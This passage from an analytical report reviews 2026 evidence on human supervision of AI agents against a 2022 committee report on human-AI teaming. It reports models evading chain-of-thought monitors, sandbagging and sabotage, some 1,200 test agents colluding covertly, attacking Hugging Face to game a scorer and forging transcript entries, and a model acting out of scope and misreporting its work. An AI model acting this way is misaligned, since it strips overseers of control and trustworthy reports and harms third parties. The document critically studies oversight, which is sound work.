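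The evidence on perception and bias is thinner. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) claims that AI often misperceives the world, citing a 2024 study of objects in unusual poses. Developers have since replaced the models of that time, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. Hidden bias does persist. Chatbots tend to favour whatever view the user has expressed, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell how much her opinion influenced it.

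The evidence no longer supports the committee's judgement as stated. Agents can handle some kinds of novel situation, though not reliably enough for long and consequential work. The committee's four limits all concern things AI fails to do, whereas the more troubling cases in 2026 involved agents that could do a task but used unauthorised means. Tamindir reports that the models in the GDPx benchmark broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

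### The search for a human-AI language

Language processing has changed the most. In 2022 the National Academies listed seven gaps in research on teamwork, and one was that little work had gone into "a human-AI language to replace natural language". The committee thought ordinary language might be too ambiguous for a team. Dogs and their handlers communicate with signals, and pilots and soldiers use brevity codes, which are short words with fixed meanings. Research Objective 3-1 therefore included developing a new language for people and AI systems.

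After language models came into general use, people began to direct agents in plain sentences. This removed most of the need for a special language, but requests could still be ambiguous. Anthropic sampled the times its programming agent stopped work and found that 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 35 percent were to offer the user a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions).

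A programmer has time for these exchanges, but an officer who tells an agent to "keep the road clear" may not find out until too late that the agent applied the order to friendly traffic as well. A short list of commands with agreed meanings might still be useful for urgent orders, even if the rest of the conversation is in English.

### How often people check an agent

Anthropic's study of millions of interactions is among the largest on how people supervise agents in ordinary work. Its most detailed figures come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users can turn this off, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. In the study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

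| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action automatically | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt the agent | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

The figures for automatic approval compare people with fewer than 50 sessions and people with about 750. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a user who approves each action has a level 5 system, which waits for her approval before acting. A user who approves everything in advance has something close to level 7, because the agent acts and she then sees what it has done. The committee had accepted this kind of on-the-loop control for tasks too fast for a person, such as cyber defence, but programmers were choosing it for work that could have waited for their approval.

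Most turns lasted under a minute, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic thinks experienced users are delegating sensibly. They interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, and they would presumably interrupt less if they had stopped paying attention. The company also expects people to develop better instincts for when the agent needs help.

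The figures fit that interpretation, but they would also fit a less comfortable one. A beginner who sees a bad action coming can refuse it when the agent asks, so she has no need to interrupt. Once she switches to automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent. Interruptions would therefore rise even if she caught fewer mistakes in total. Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes either. If the 32 percent that supplied context or corrections applied equally to experienced users, they would be correcting the agent in about

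0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.03

of its turns, or 3 in every 100.

Whether users interrupt often enough depends on how often the agent goes wrong. A user who interrupts 3 turns in 100 to correct serious mistakes is supervising well if the agent makes 4 such mistakes, but is missing three-quarters of them if it makes 12. Anthropic's success figures suggest that its own staff were not letting the work deteriorate, although Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

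Researchers could use the methods of earlier experiments to distinguish lost awareness from sensible delegation. They could pause an agent at an unpredictable moment and ask the user which files it has changed, why, and what it will do next, and they could plant errors and count how many she stops. If she answers well and stops the serious errors, she has delegated part of the job and kept the awareness she needs. A user who cannot say what the agent has been doing for the past twenty minutes is out of the loop, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

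Comparing newer users with long-term ones can mislead, because people who distrust an agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. Anthropic cites a separate 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. But acceptance, like automatic approval, may reflect either good judgement or habit.

Programming is also a favourable case because programmers can test code, compare it with the previous version and review it before release, so they don't have to watch the agent while it works. Commanders cannot test an evacuation plan by carrying it out a few times first. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

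The study also looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of the simplest actions, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent of the most complex. Those percentages are upper limits, because the classifier, again Claude, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People are less involved in the work where a mistake would be hardest to spot. Anthropic suggests that nobody can approve each step when there are hundreds, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, but neither explanation makes the mistakes easier to find. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring about current use but is weak evidence about military use, where many actions would be irreversible.

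The agent's own questions offer some protection. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are a modest version of the alert the committee asked for in Research Objective 6-2. They depend on Claude Code detecting its own uncertainty, and Anthropic does not claim that the agent asks at the right moments.

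Anthropic concludes that governments should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and step in, rather than require a person to approve every action. The NATO working group quoted by the committee took a similar view of meaningful control, but its conditions included a sufficient understanding of the situation. Anthropic measured users' behavior but not their understanding, so its study cannot show that they met that condition.

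### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A user could in principle keep up with an agent by reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. This seems to be what the committee wanted from a display, since it gives the system's reasons as the work proceeds. It is useful only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

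In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Two models chose "A" more often on new questions after seeing worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". In another test, the prompt gave no worked examples but suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. In both tests, the models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned these influences and often gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

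Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. An officer who relied on the stated reasons would usually not have learned what had changed the model's answer.

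These experiments used questions that a model could answer without writing out much of its reasoning. On a harder task, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to keep track of them, which makes them harder to leave out. Many researchers have therefore regarded chains of thought as useful for catching misbehaviour, even if they are an incomplete record. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

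A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability here means the extent to which the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour, according to Astra's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports that the score on one measure of this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent.

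OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The company stressed that most of the evidence came from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

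Part of the evidence for better behaviour was a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Only detected misbehaviour is flagged, so flags can halve while behaviour stays the same. For example, if an older model misbehaves in 20 tasks out of 1,000 and the monitor catches 90 percent, there will be 18 flags. If a newer model misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches 45 percent, there will be 9. Lower detection is probably not the whole explanation for Astra's result, because OpenAI had other evidence that Astra was better aligned and a monitor can also check actions. But a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model has also become harder to monitor.

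Some of the difficulty may come from the software's design. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that can repeat part of their internal processing before they write anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard.

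The committee had warned that deep learning might never be fully explainable and that people might trust its explanations more than they should. It assumed that designers would build the explanations, well or badly, and did not consider that a system could shape its own explanation to get past the person or program checking it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large number of agents, which it had intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

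Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, but still tried to get a passing mark. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents were targeting the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A version of the report on LessWrong describes one agent that called another's activity malicious and did not take part.

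The three investigators spent six days in all at OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR stated that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The incident is therefore better evidence of how the agents behaved than of what their supervisors knew at the time.

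The committee had expected people and AI systems to differ over goals when circumstances changed or when one side had more information. Here the testers and the agents nominally had the same goal, a passing mark, but the testers valued it as evidence of skill, while the agents pursued it by any means that might produce it. The committee had acknowledged that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear" and suggested that teammates could have different goals as long as these did not conflict, a standard the agents met among themselves.

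The agents met several of the committee's criteria for a team better than the synthetic pilot had. They took different roles, depended on each other's findings and volunteered information. They also settled on a few coordinating words, among them HOLD, VETO and STOP, much like the brevity codes the committee had admired. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, a kind of sacrifice the committee had proposed as a measure of cooperation. In Research Objective 3-2, the committee had also suggested that an AI system might coordinate a team by assigning members and passing messages between them. One agent did this, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with it.

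The committee expected good teamwork by an AI system to help the person in charge, but these agents would have scored highly on its measures of teamwork even though the team was missing its people. A measure of cooperation needs to specify whom the agent is cooperating with and for what purpose.

Nobody could have supervised the exchange by reading it. The 70,000 messages arrived over about five days, or roughly 14,000 a day. At ten seconds each, a person would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so keeping up would have taken five people reading without a pause. The agents' reasoning was also much longer than their messages. On-the-loop control over a network of this size depends on other software to select what a person should look at.

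That software may not be able to rely on the records. Agents had added false entries to about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined. The entries were small and easy to notice, and they seem to have been trials. Even so, they put a supervisor in the situation the committee described in its account of distrust, in which she can no longer rely on a system's past record and has to look for signs of deception. The committee had imagined this happening only after an enemy tampered with the system.

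The committee came closest to anticipating the incident in Research Objective 6-3, where it warned that several AI systems supervised by one person might affect each other in unplanned ways. Research Objective 7-6 covered larger networks, but mainly how trust and distrust spread through them. The committee did not foresee that agents might form a network their designers had tried to prevent, or that a system on one's own side might attack a third party without enemy involvement.

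### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model had not met OpenAI's standard for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. In some tests it carried on without asking permission, and in some it misreported its actions.

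Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but if it never stops at an obstacle, it will eventually get round one that somebody put there deliberately. The committee wanted people to be able to direct an AI system while it worked, which is harder when the system does not check with them and its report of what it has done may be wrong.

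The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a related weakness in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute. It carried out an attack outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, its reasoning identified an action as out of scope, but it went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. The committee tended to treat understanding an instruction and following it as a single issue, but better training in what a mission requires would not have helped in the runs where the model had already identified the action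 as out of scope.

Another OpenAI model, still in training, reached a public chatbot on September 20 although the company had meant to keep it off the internet. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alarm did what the committee wanted an alarm to do, but most of the delay came after it, and an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. Mint does not explain the delay, but people who receive such a warning have to find out what the system has done and whether the warning is genuine.

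### Endsley's ironies of AI

Mica Endsley returned to the subject a year after the committee's report in "Ironies of Artificial Intelligence" (2023). The title refers to Bainbridge's paper on the ironies of automation, which had pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate while making them less fit to perform them. Endsley thought this still applied and added five ironies specific to AI:

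- AI is still not very intelligent, whatever its name suggests.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it becomes, the harder it is for people to understand.
- The more capable it becomes, the less able people are to adapt their own behaviour to make up for its shortcomings.
- Its limits and biases become more obscure as it improves, so people find it harder to know when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how trustworthy it is.

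The first irony is weaker now, for the same reasons as the committee's list of limits. The others do not depend on AI being weak and mostly grow stronger as it improves. A fluent agent with a five-hour time horizon gives its user fewer failures to learn from than the software of 2023 did. The third irony is the least certain. Anthropic's experienced users changed how they supervised the agent, which is a kind of adaptation, but nobody has shown that this made up for the agent's shortcomings.

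### The HFES statement

In March 2026, HFES, which has over 3,000 members, issued a statement that quoted the 2022 report's five effects of automation on people. It urged Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transportation unless the AI met certain conditions. HFES issued the statement during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over whether the military could use the company's models without restrictions, and sided with Anthropic.

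The conditions follow the committee's work closely. An AI system would have to show people much the same information the committee had listed for a transparent display. It would have to be accountable to human decision makers and protected against attack. Before anyone used it, testers would have to establish that it worked in its intended setting, that they could detect and correct unexpected behaviour, and that the people overseeing it could notice its errors.

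HFES based its case partly on the claim that AI was not yet intelligent enough for such work, citing some studies of chatbots from 2024 and 2025. This part of the case will need frequent revision, but the demand for testing does not depend on it, because a very capable agent that leaves its authorised scope would fail the conditions just as a less capable one would. HFES also cited research in which agents misreported their own actions, six months before OpenAI gave such misreporting as a reason for shelving a model.

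The conditions may be stricter than HFES intended. HFES wants people to see an AI system's intentions, but the experiments on stated reasoning suggest that nobody can yet verify an agent's account of why it acts. Congress could require only transparency about actions, which software outside the agent can record. Requiring reliable transparency about intentions would effectively ban language-model agents in those fields for now.

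### Whether the theory of team awareness needs revision

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, ask what agents do to the theory behind much of the committee's report. In that theory, teammates can coordinate if their awareness of the situation is compatible, and they correct any differences as they work together. Lou and colleagues think this assumes that a teammate's behaviour stays within fairly stable bounds. They describe three kinds of uncertainty that agents introduce:

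- Trajectory uncertainty concerns what the agent will do, because it chooses and revises its steps as it goes along.
- Epistemic uncertainty concerns whether its reports and plans are well founded, because it writes fluently either way.
- Regime uncertainty concerns whether it is still the same agent, because an update, a new tool or its memory of earlier sessions can change how it behaves.

Suppose an officer and an agent agree at nine o'clock that a convoy will take the hill road. At ten the agent learns of a landslide, plans a new route, and requests the fuel for it from another unit's depot. At eleven it reports that the convoy is on schedule. The officer and the agent both know the goal, the trucks' position and the arrival time, but the officer does not know that the other unit is now short of fuel. Lou and colleagues describe this possibility as shared awareness alongside a loss of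 oversight. They also argue that repeated updates can widen a gap instead of closing it. This could happen if the officer took each "on schedule" report as further evidence that the agent was following the original plan.

Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment. Some of the argument restates concerns the committee already had. The committee discussed systems whose behaviour changes after training, which is regime uncertainty, and it worried that people who delegate a long series of tasks at once would lose track of them. Endsley's theory can also describe the officer's mistake without revision, since she did not know something her job required her to know. But the older theory gives no reason to expect that two teammates who agree, and who keep checking that they agree, might be no safer as a result.

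Lou and colleagues would extend the theory rather than discard it, for example by measuring how closely a person's and an agent's projections match. Their analysis covers only one person working with one agent, so it would need further work before it applied to cases like the Hugging Face incident, where agents mostly coordinated with other agents.

To study projections, researchers could pause the work, ask the officer and the agent separately to predict the agent's next five steps, and compare the answers. They would then need to let the agent continue and record what it did as a third measurement. If the two predictions matched but the agent departed from them at the third step, the agreement would have made the officer more confident but would not have helped her control the agent.
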